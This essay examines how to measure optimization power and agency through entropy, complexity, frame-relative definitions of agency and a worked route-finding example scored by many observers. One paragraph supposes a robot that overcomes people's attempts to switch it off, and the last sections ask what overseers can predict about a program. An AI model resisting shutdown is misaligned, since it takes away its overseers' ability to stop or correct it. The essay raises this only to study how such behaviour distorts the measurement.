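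The tidy room fits this idea well. If each toy has eight possible places, a typical jumble takes about 33 bits to describe, while "everything on the shelf" takes only a few. But suppose a set designer has to arrange the toys to match a photograph of one particular jumble. The room takes 33 bits to describe both before and after the work, so the designer has achieved nothing by this measure. The same work scores 33 bits under an ordering that puts the photographed arrangement first. The measure has the opposite problem with erasing a hard disk, where replacing complicated contents with a row of zeros counts as a great deal of optimization even if the owner wanted to keep the files.

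The measurer must also choose a description language. As with Kosoy's measure, changing the language changes the complexity by at most a constant, but with only 33 bits involved, that constant could be larger than the difference in complexity between a tidy room and an untidy one.

The level of detail matters even more. Suppose someone describes a sealed room atom by atom on a fine grid, and the laws that govern it are deterministic and reversible. A program that contains those laws can calculate the state after t steps from the initial state, or the initial state from the later one. The complexities of the two states therefore satisfy

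|K(xₜ) − K(x₀)| ≤ K(t) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, x₀ and xₜ are the initial and later states, and c is a constant that covers the laws of physics. For any number of steps up to a billion billion, K(t) is not much more than 60 bits. Describing the molecules in an ice cube takes more than 10²³ bits, so the complexity of the whole sealed room hardly changes. A freezer makes ice simpler only by making the air around it more complex. To find a large drop, we have to look at one part of the room or use a coarse description, such as a list of where the toys are.

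### Why ice melts

A similar difficulty arises with entropy in thermodynamics. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements fit a coarse description, such as a temperature and a volume. Altair notes that optimization power is the same kind of quantity with the sign reversed, and that its coarse description is "at least as good as the outcome reached".

In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), the physicist E. T. Jaynes held that entropy depends on the variables an experimenter chooses to control. His later essay on mixing gases describes two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart. As far as anyone can measure, mixing them changes nothing, so the entropy stays the same. Then somebody makes a new solvent, "whifnium", that dissolves one kind of argon but not the other. An experimenter with whifnium can extract useful work from the mixing, and must therefore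 say that mixing raises the entropy. With equal amounts of the two gases, the increase is 1 bit per atom, and one mole of atoms in total could supply up to 1.7 kilojoules of work at room temperature.

Grad (1961) wrote that one object may have many entropies, each worthwhile. The right one depends on the phenomenon, the precision available, the method of description and what the person wants to know.

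A commenter in the thread about the robot found it hard to accept Jaynes's view that coarse descriptions only reflect our uncertainty. The view seems to imply that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain of their state, and that can't be why they melt.

Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) defend an account that avoids this conclusion. J. Willard Gibbs defined entropy for a probability distribution over states, while Ludwig Boltzmann defined it for an individual system, based on how many states look the same as the system's actual state on a large scale. The two agree closely for a large system in equilibrium, but Goldstein and colleagues argue that only Boltzmann's corresponds to thermodynamic entropy away from equilibrium, as with ice in a warm room. On Boltzmann's account, the ice melts because far more arrangements of the molecules in the room look like water than like ice,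 and the molecules reach them whether or not anyone is uncertain. Physicists haven't dropped Gibbs's definition, though. Brown and Mackey (2015) find it curious that experiments measure single systems, as Boltzmann's approach assumes, yet Gibbs's approach gives a sensible entropy at equilibrium.

Boltzmann's entropy answers the worry about ice, but someone still has to choose which large-scale features make two states count as the same. Measuring optimization power requires the same kind of choice. The robot's motors put the toys on the shelf regardless of what anyone knows, but the number of bits depends on how we group the room's states.

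Physics has one advantage here, because an experiment can expose a poor choice of variables. Someone who had never heard of whifnium would calculate that mixing the two kinds of argon can't supply any work, and an experiment with whifnium would show that it can. No experiment seems able to show that a tidy room is worth 33 bits rather than 11.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that measuring agency always requires choices like these, and that where to draw a system's boundary, which mattered for the driver, is only one of them. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. A reference frame supplies a choice for each of these four conditions.

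| Condition | What the frame has to supply | Example for the tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A division between the system and its surroundings | Whether the charging dock is part of the robot |
| Source of action | A reference such as a set of causal variables | Whether the variables include the person who pressed "start" |
| Goals | A principle for recognizing meaningful goals | Whether "leave the toys where they fall" counts as one |
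| Adaptation | The changes in behaviour that count | Whether reaching left for a toy on the left counts |

To discuss whether a system is the source of its actions, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The bird seems to act and the wall doesn't, but that judgment again depends on which causal variables we choose. Goals raise the same problem as the coin string, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees may have that as its goal. To rule out such a goal, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing how it responds to the same situation.

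The argument makes a stronger case that a frame is needed than that the choice of frame changes the answer much. For the source of action, for example, Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers in some cases. Every sensible frame could still give the same answer about the robot. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that one could be chosen for how well it predicts or explains.

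*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the perspective rather than the system, and therefore not objective. It instead examines how the system processes information. A system can't have agency if it only reacts to its inputs, or if it has a memory but follows fixed rules, because the system's own activity has to change the rules. But we can describe a neural network that learns as having changing rules, or as having one fixed learning rule and a large memory for its connection strengths, so someone still has to choose a description before applying the test.

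A quantity can also be objective and still depend on a frame. A train's speed measured from the platform differs from its speed measured from another train, but anyone can convert one figure to the other. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined frames precisely enough for such a conversion. With optimization power, two observers who agree on the ordering can already convert their scores using the ratio of their tail probabilities.

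Other researchers include the frame in their definitions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines an agent relative to a causal model, a utility function and a standard of rationality. Anything with a constant utility function is an agent under this definition, because all its actions are equally good. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. In one example, a learning system consists of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward. Neither part maximizes the true reward, but in a coarser model that treats them as one agent, that agent pursues it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) likewise makes its claims about agents relative to a stated way of observing them and a stated length of time, and compares systems only when both match.

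*Agents Without Agency* takes the more radical view that agency is a judgement emerging from social interaction, not something we can locate or quantify in an individual. If that is right, we couldn't measure the robot's agency against any baseline. The robot's 11 bits would still be valid, because they measure how improbable a tidy room was, not what kind of thing the robot is.

### Scoring the experiment and the physical accounts

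The controlled experiment is stable once everyone agrees on the procedure. An engineer who understands the robot and a visitor who has never seen one would get the same score, apart from sampling error. The score over all trajectories is equally stable if people use the same state space and measure. Kolmogorov complexity is stable in principle, but estimates of it may fall, as may estimates of Kosoy's measure.

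All of these approaches can distinguish some strong optimizers from weak ones. In the experiment, a robot that always tidies the room averages 11 bits and one that succeeds half the time averages 5.5. But with only two states, a robot that tidies in a minute scores the same as one that takes all day. Flint's robustness could distinguish two robots that both always succeed, if one of them copes with more disturbances. It works less well for solvers that don't improve a state step by step, such as a reader's example of a program that uses algebra to find the minimum of a function in a single calculation. Complexity is the least useful here because it doesn't depend on the ordering, so it can't distinguish a set designer who matches the photograph from one who fails.

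Dovetail's *Defining optimization* holds that powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can strongly optimize their environment. Where someone can run the comparison, comparing outcomes with and without a system measures that ability directly. For a system that affects the whole world, no second world can serve as a control, so the baseline has to come from a model and again depends on an observer, the person who builds the model. Flint's definition is too broad to serve as an alarm. The reviewer pointed out that, under it, bacteria optimize for infection and runaway warming optimizes for higher temperatures, and that these risks need very different solutions from those of AI.

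Flint's attention to disturbances is still valuable because, as Rohin Shah noted in a comment on the essay, disturbances may include people trying to turn the system off. This possibility also affects the experiment with the switched-off robot. A robot that can overcome an attempt to switch it off will tidy the room in the control trials too, so the experimenter will find a tidy room every time and give the robot 0 bits.

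## One route-finding program scored by every observer

The scores for the driver, the chess programs and the tidying robot differ partly because the tasks differed and partly because the observers did. We can separate the two effects by having every observer score the same invented delivery. Yudkowsky warned in *Measuring Optimization Power* that nobody will be able to calculate an exact score for most real problems, but this delivery is small enough to score exactly.

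A vehicle passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each. Each of the 1,024 possible routes ends at a different address, and one of those addresses is the depot. A route-finding program steers the vehicle to the depot. Reaching the depot is the best outcome and all other addresses are equally bad, so the tail probability is the baseline chance of reaching the depot.

Two more facts about the program matter to some of the observers. It has succeeded on 90 percent of similar deliveries. It also guesses each turn before it searches the map, and each guess is right with probability 3/4, independently of the others.

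| Observer | Baseline chance of reaching the depot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a random turn at every junction | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| Knows the goal and the 90 percent success rate | 9/10 | 0.15 bits |
| Thinks eight destinations equally likely and success certain | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| The program itself, using its first guesses | (3/4)¹⁰, or about 1/18 | 4.15 bits |
| Analyst who finds six junctions obvious and guesses at four | 1/16 | 4 bits |
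| Reasoner with enough computation to settle eight junctions, who guesses at two | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Fully informed observer | 1 | 0 bits |
| Observer who removes the program and leaves the vehicle standing still | 0 | Infinite |

Two scores can be close without measuring similar things. The arrival scores 4.15 bits against the program's first guesses and 4 bits against the analyst's knowledge, but the first guesses are somewhat unreliable at every junction, while the analyst is certain at six junctions and has no idea at the other four. If the route had ten more junctions that the analyst found obvious, the analyst's score would stay at 4 bits, while the score against the first guesses would double to 8.3 bits.

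The observer who knows the success rate gives the lowest score above zero. Like the passenger who trusted the driver, this observer gives less credit to a more reliable program. Suppose a worse program reaches the depot on half of its deliveries, and the observer knows this. Each of its arrivals scores 1 bit, so it averages 0.5 bits over all its deliveries, while the better program averages 0.14. Measured against random turns, the better program averages 9 bits and the worse one 5.

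### Changing only what someone knows

Even if the route stays the same, the scores can fall as the observers learn more. If someone announces that the vehicle is going to the depot, the score for the observer who was considering eight destinations drops from 3 bits to 0. If the analyst runs a copy of the program and watches which way it turns, the analyst's score drops from 4 bits to 0. Learning the right turn at one of the two unsettled junctions lowers the reasoner's score from 2 bits to 1. If a longer record shows that the program succeeds 99 percent of the time, the score for the observer who relies on the success rate drops from 0.15 bits to 0.01.

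The program can also learn. If training raises the accuracy of its first guesses at each junction from 3/4 to 0.99, its score for the same arrival falls from 4.15 bits to 0.14.

None of this affects the score against random turns, which stays at 10 bits. Only a fact about the roads can change it. For example, if a barrier turns out to block the wrong road at one junction, nine choices remain and the score is 9 bits.

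We can also keep the analyst's score stable by not updating the beliefs it is based on. In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Demski suggests that an observer deciding whether to endorse a system should probably use their prior beliefs instead of their beliefs after learning more. In the delivery example, an analyst who runs the copy on Tuesday would then keep using Monday's beliefs, and the arrival would still score 4 bits. But someone has to choose which day's beliefs to use. A month earlier, before studying the town, the same analyst might have found none of the junctions obvious and scored the arrival at 10 bits.

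### A vehicle on rails

A second vehicle runs on rails that lead only to the depot. Nothing steers it, but it passes the same ten junctions and arrives as reliably as a vehicle steered by any program could.

Comparing each vehicle's route with random turns distinguishes the two vehicles, provided that we choose only among the turns each vehicle can make. The rail vehicle has one way forward at every junction, so it would reach the depot even with random turns and scores 0 bits, while the program scores 10. An observer who only counted the addresses on the map would give both vehicles 10 bits.

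The analyst and the reasoner can also tell the vehicles apart once they see the rails. Either of them would reach the depot in the rail vehicle, so that vehicle scores 0 bits. The program scores 4 bits for the analyst and 2 for the reasoner. This difference disappears when the analyst has watched the copy or the reasoner can settle all ten junctions.

The other observers do worse. Someone who thinks both vehicles could be heading for any of eight addresses gives each 3 bits, then 0 after learning the destination. The observer who knows the success rates gives the rail vehicle 0 bits and the program 0.15, but only because the rails never fail. A program that never failed would also score 0. The rail vehicle has no first guess to use as a baseline. The fully informed observer gives both vehicles 0 bits, and if both stand still in the baseline, both arrivals score infinity.

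The fully informed observer knows how the vehicles differ, even though the score doesn't show it. If we moved the depot to each of the 1,024 addresses in turn and the program kept its 90 percent success rate, the program would reach the depot about 922 times, while the rail vehicle would reach it once. The observer can predict all of those trips. Demski remarks in *Vingean Agency* that Yudkowsky's measure arguably belongs with observers who can't predict the agent, and Flint's account with observers who know everything about the system. This test is close to Flint's approach because it depends on what the vehicle would do under changed conditions, not on what anyone fails to know. Someone still has to choose the conditions. Blocking a road on the route would show no difference between the vehicles, because no other route reaches the depot and both would be stopped.

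### The observers against the three tests

| Observer | Stable | Non-trivial | Safety-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random turns | Yes, if the map and the options stay fixed | Yes, up to the limit set by the task | Partly: measures steering, harmful or not |
| Goal and success rate | No | No: a more reliable program averages less | Hardly |
| Eight possible destinations | No: 3 bits fall to 0 | Barely: ignores how hard the route is | Hardly: rare goals score highest |
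| Program's first guesses | Yes when outsiders learn, no when the program does | Within one program, but not between programs | Partly: shows when quick tests mislead |
| Analyst | No: 4 bits fall to 0 | Until the analyst can match the program | Yes, for judging oversight |
| Reasoner who can settle eight junctions | Only if its facts and computation stay fixed | Until the reasoner can match the program | Partly: shows whether a cheap program would do |
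| Fully informed observer | Yes | No: always 0 | No |
| Program removed, vehicle still | Yes | No: every arrival is infinite | No |

Even the positive values in the last column are generous, because every score would be the same if the vehicle carried explosives instead of parcels and the program still ranked the depot first.

### Is one observer privileged?

Random turns seem to be the strongest candidate for the baseline. The score measured against them stays the same whatever the observers learn about the program, and it distinguishes the program from the rails. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought a baseline might sometimes be objective, for instance when we know all outcomes are equally possible. The invented town seems to be such a case, since each junction has two roads and there is no reason to favour either.

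But the town is symmetrical only because the example assumes it. The vehicle could also stop for good at any junction. If the baseline counts stopping as a third option, a random choice has a 1 in 3 chance of continuing correctly each time, and the arrival scores 15.8 bits instead of 10. The program's behaviour doesn't determine whether the baseline should include stopping. Altair described a comparison with every possible trajectory as a natural baseline, but in the same discussion he wrote that optimization is "only meaningful relative to some other expectation".

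*Agency in Physics* (2020) offers an explanation of why we keep having to choose an observer. It treats agency as a way of describing events that ignores some of the physical connections between them, and defines the agent as the system whose connections a given description leaves out. A person pushing a piston can compress a gas, and so can wind driving air down a mountain. Physics describes both as interactions between the gas and something else, and we call such an interaction an action when we ignore what caused it. In the delivery example, the random-turns observer ignores the connection between the program's map and its turns. The fully informed observer ignores nothing, so it has no agent to credit. To show that one observer is privileged, we would need a reason to ignore that connection regardless of what we wanted to know.

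Demski considered a way to avoid choosing an observer. He thought it possible that agency is just Vingean agency from some perspective, so that a system would count as an agent if any suitable observer saw it as one. This would wrongly count the rail vehicle as an agent, because a passenger who can't see the rails but knows that the vehicle always reaches the depot can predict its destination but not its turns. Ruling out that passenger requires a rule about what observers must know, which is the choice the proposal was supposed to avoid.

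Some observers are better than others, even though we have found no privileged one. Three of them fail the non-triviality test and cannot measure how strongly the program steers: the one who knows the success rate, the fully informed one, and the one who leaves the vehicle standing still.

### Do only comparisons under one observer count?

One could use the measure only to compare systems, always with the same observer, which would prevent some mistakes. If the analyst scores one program at 4 bits and a random-turns observer scores another at 10, the second program looks far stronger, although both made the same trip. The same mistake is harder to notice when each program is scored against its own first guesses, as AlphaZero and Leela were, because the observer then changes with the program.

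We have to hold the task fixed as well as the observer. Another commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents whose goals can be changed, one given an easy task and the other an impossible one. The commenter asked whether a good measure should rate them equally, because they are the same apart from their goals, or favour the one that succeeds, and concluded that we should only compare agents with the same utility function. In the town, the program would score 2 bits against random turns if sent to an address two junctions away, but it scores 10 for the trip to the depot, even though the observer and the program are the same in both cases.

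The restriction also rules out useful comparisons between observers. For the same arrival at the depot, subtracting the analyst's 4 bits from the 10 bits for random turns leaves 6 bits, one for each of the six junctions that the analyst finds obvious. Subtracting the 4.15 bits for the program's first guesses instead leaves 5.85 bits, which is how much better those guesses are than chance. An individual score is also meaningful, since 10 bits means that random turns would succeed one time in 1,024. So the claim is right about ranking systems but too strong as a general rule. The commenter who raised the possibility of an objective baseline gave the more modest advice to keep careful track of the baseline one is using.

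### Letting the question choose the observer

The remaining claim is that the right observer depends on what we want to know. As a precedent, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so we should ask what it is adaptive to. They also cite the neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision separately as hardware, algorithm and computation.

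Choosing the observer to fit the question would let a company selling the program report 10 bits to its customers and 0.15 to a safety inspector, and both figures would be correct. An evaluator therefore has to choose the question before seeing the scores, much as an observer of coin flips has to name a string before the first flip. Then five practical questions each have a reasonable observer, though all of the answers need to be used with care.

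Comparing the program with a driver that turns at random shows how capable the program is, but the result can mislead if it leaves out the number of attempts. One of Yudkowsky's commenters made this complaint. The commenter thought the score depended mostly on the size of the problem and asked why anyone would call it "power". For example, a machine that tries every route in turn until it finds the depot always succeeds within 1,024 attempts. It gets the same 10 bits as the program, which needed one attempt. If the random driver also gets 1,024 attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of reaching the depot, and the machine's score drops to 0.66 bits.

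The task can also limit how much of a program's ability shows in its score. Another commenter ranked games by how much intelligence can affect the result, from fair roulette, where it has no effect, through blackjack to chess. If the roads at nine of the ten junctions soon rejoined, only one choice would matter, and even the best program could score no more than 1 bit.

Comparing the program with random turns also doesn't show whether a program using much less computation would have done as well. A later commenter separated power, which we can observe regardless of how a mind searches, from effort, which depends on the search method. A reasoner with limited computation is a better observer for measuring effort. A reasoner who can work out the turn at k junctions scores the arrival at 10 − k bits, so we can report the scores for a range of reasoners instead of a single number. Demski similarly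 recommends judging systems from a variety of baselines, including some from different complexity classes. These scores mislead if the reasoner's method is poorly suited to the problem, because another method that uses no more computation may easily work out the remaining turns.

To infer the program's goal, we can use the beliefs of the observer with eight possible destinations to predict the route, as long as we keep random turns as the baseline. As with the drive to the airport, we subtract the bits needed to identify the destination from the gain over random turns. Identifying one of eight destinations takes 3 of the 10 bits, which leaves 7. If all 1,024 addresses were on the list, it would take all 10.

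MEG, the measure by MacDermott and colleagues that compares predictions from a goal with random guesses, would give the program 10 bits for the depot if it always took this route. The rail vehicle would get 0 because it never has more than one option. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their method for step-by-step problems like this one doesn't need an explicit causal model, which removes one of the choices that Abel and colleagues describe. The observer must still choose the candidate goals, and McGregor and colleagues treat describing a system by its goals as a perspective the observer may choose to take, not a property of the system.

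That choice can lead the observer to infer the wrong goal. Suppose the program's only goal is to pass a warehouse just after the fourth junction. Of the 1,024 routes, 64 pass the warehouse, and one of those ends at the depot. If the program always makes the same turns after the warehouse, it could end at the depot on every trip, and an observer who never thought of the warehouse would conclude that the depot was the goal. More trips of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, but moving the depot would, because the vehicle would keep going to the old address.

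The program's own first guesses are the natural baseline for measuring how much thinking added, and they give a score of 4.15 bits. On average, the first guesses are right at 7.5 junctions and the search has to correct 2.5. After training, the score is only 0.14 bits because the program no longer needs to search on this route, not because it has become a worse navigator.

The 3/4 accuracy at each junction also isn't enough to calculate the score, which depends on whether mistakes occur together. Suppose that on three trips out of four, the first guesses are right at all ten junctions, and on the fourth they are all wrong. Each guess is still right with probability 3/4, but the program would reach the depot without searching on three quarters of its trips, and the search would add only 0.42 bits to a successful trip. Switching the search off and counting complete deliveries is safer. If the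 mistakes are independent, about 56 out of 1,000 will arrive.

The analyst is the right observer to use when asking what overseers will miss, as long as the analyst knows what the overseers know. A score of 4 bits means the overseers would have predicted the whole route one time in 16. Running a copy lowers the score to 0, but only for this delivery. The next address may again involve four turns that nobody foresees. A commenter on *Vingean Agency* noted that even complete access to a system's internals doesn't guarantee safety, because the only way to learn what a large and complicated model will do may be to run it. If so, the overseers would have to run a copy before every delivery, giving it the same information that the real program will have.

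Overseers may not need to predict every turn. Another participant in that discussion used the example of a car mechanic, whom we expect to open the bonnet and pick up a wrench, although we can't say which repair the car needs. Similarly, an overseer might be content to know that the vehicle will keep to public roads and obey the speed limit. We can't tell from the analyst's 4 bits whether that is enough, because four unforeseen turns add up to 4 bits whether they lead down empty streets or past a school as children are leaving.
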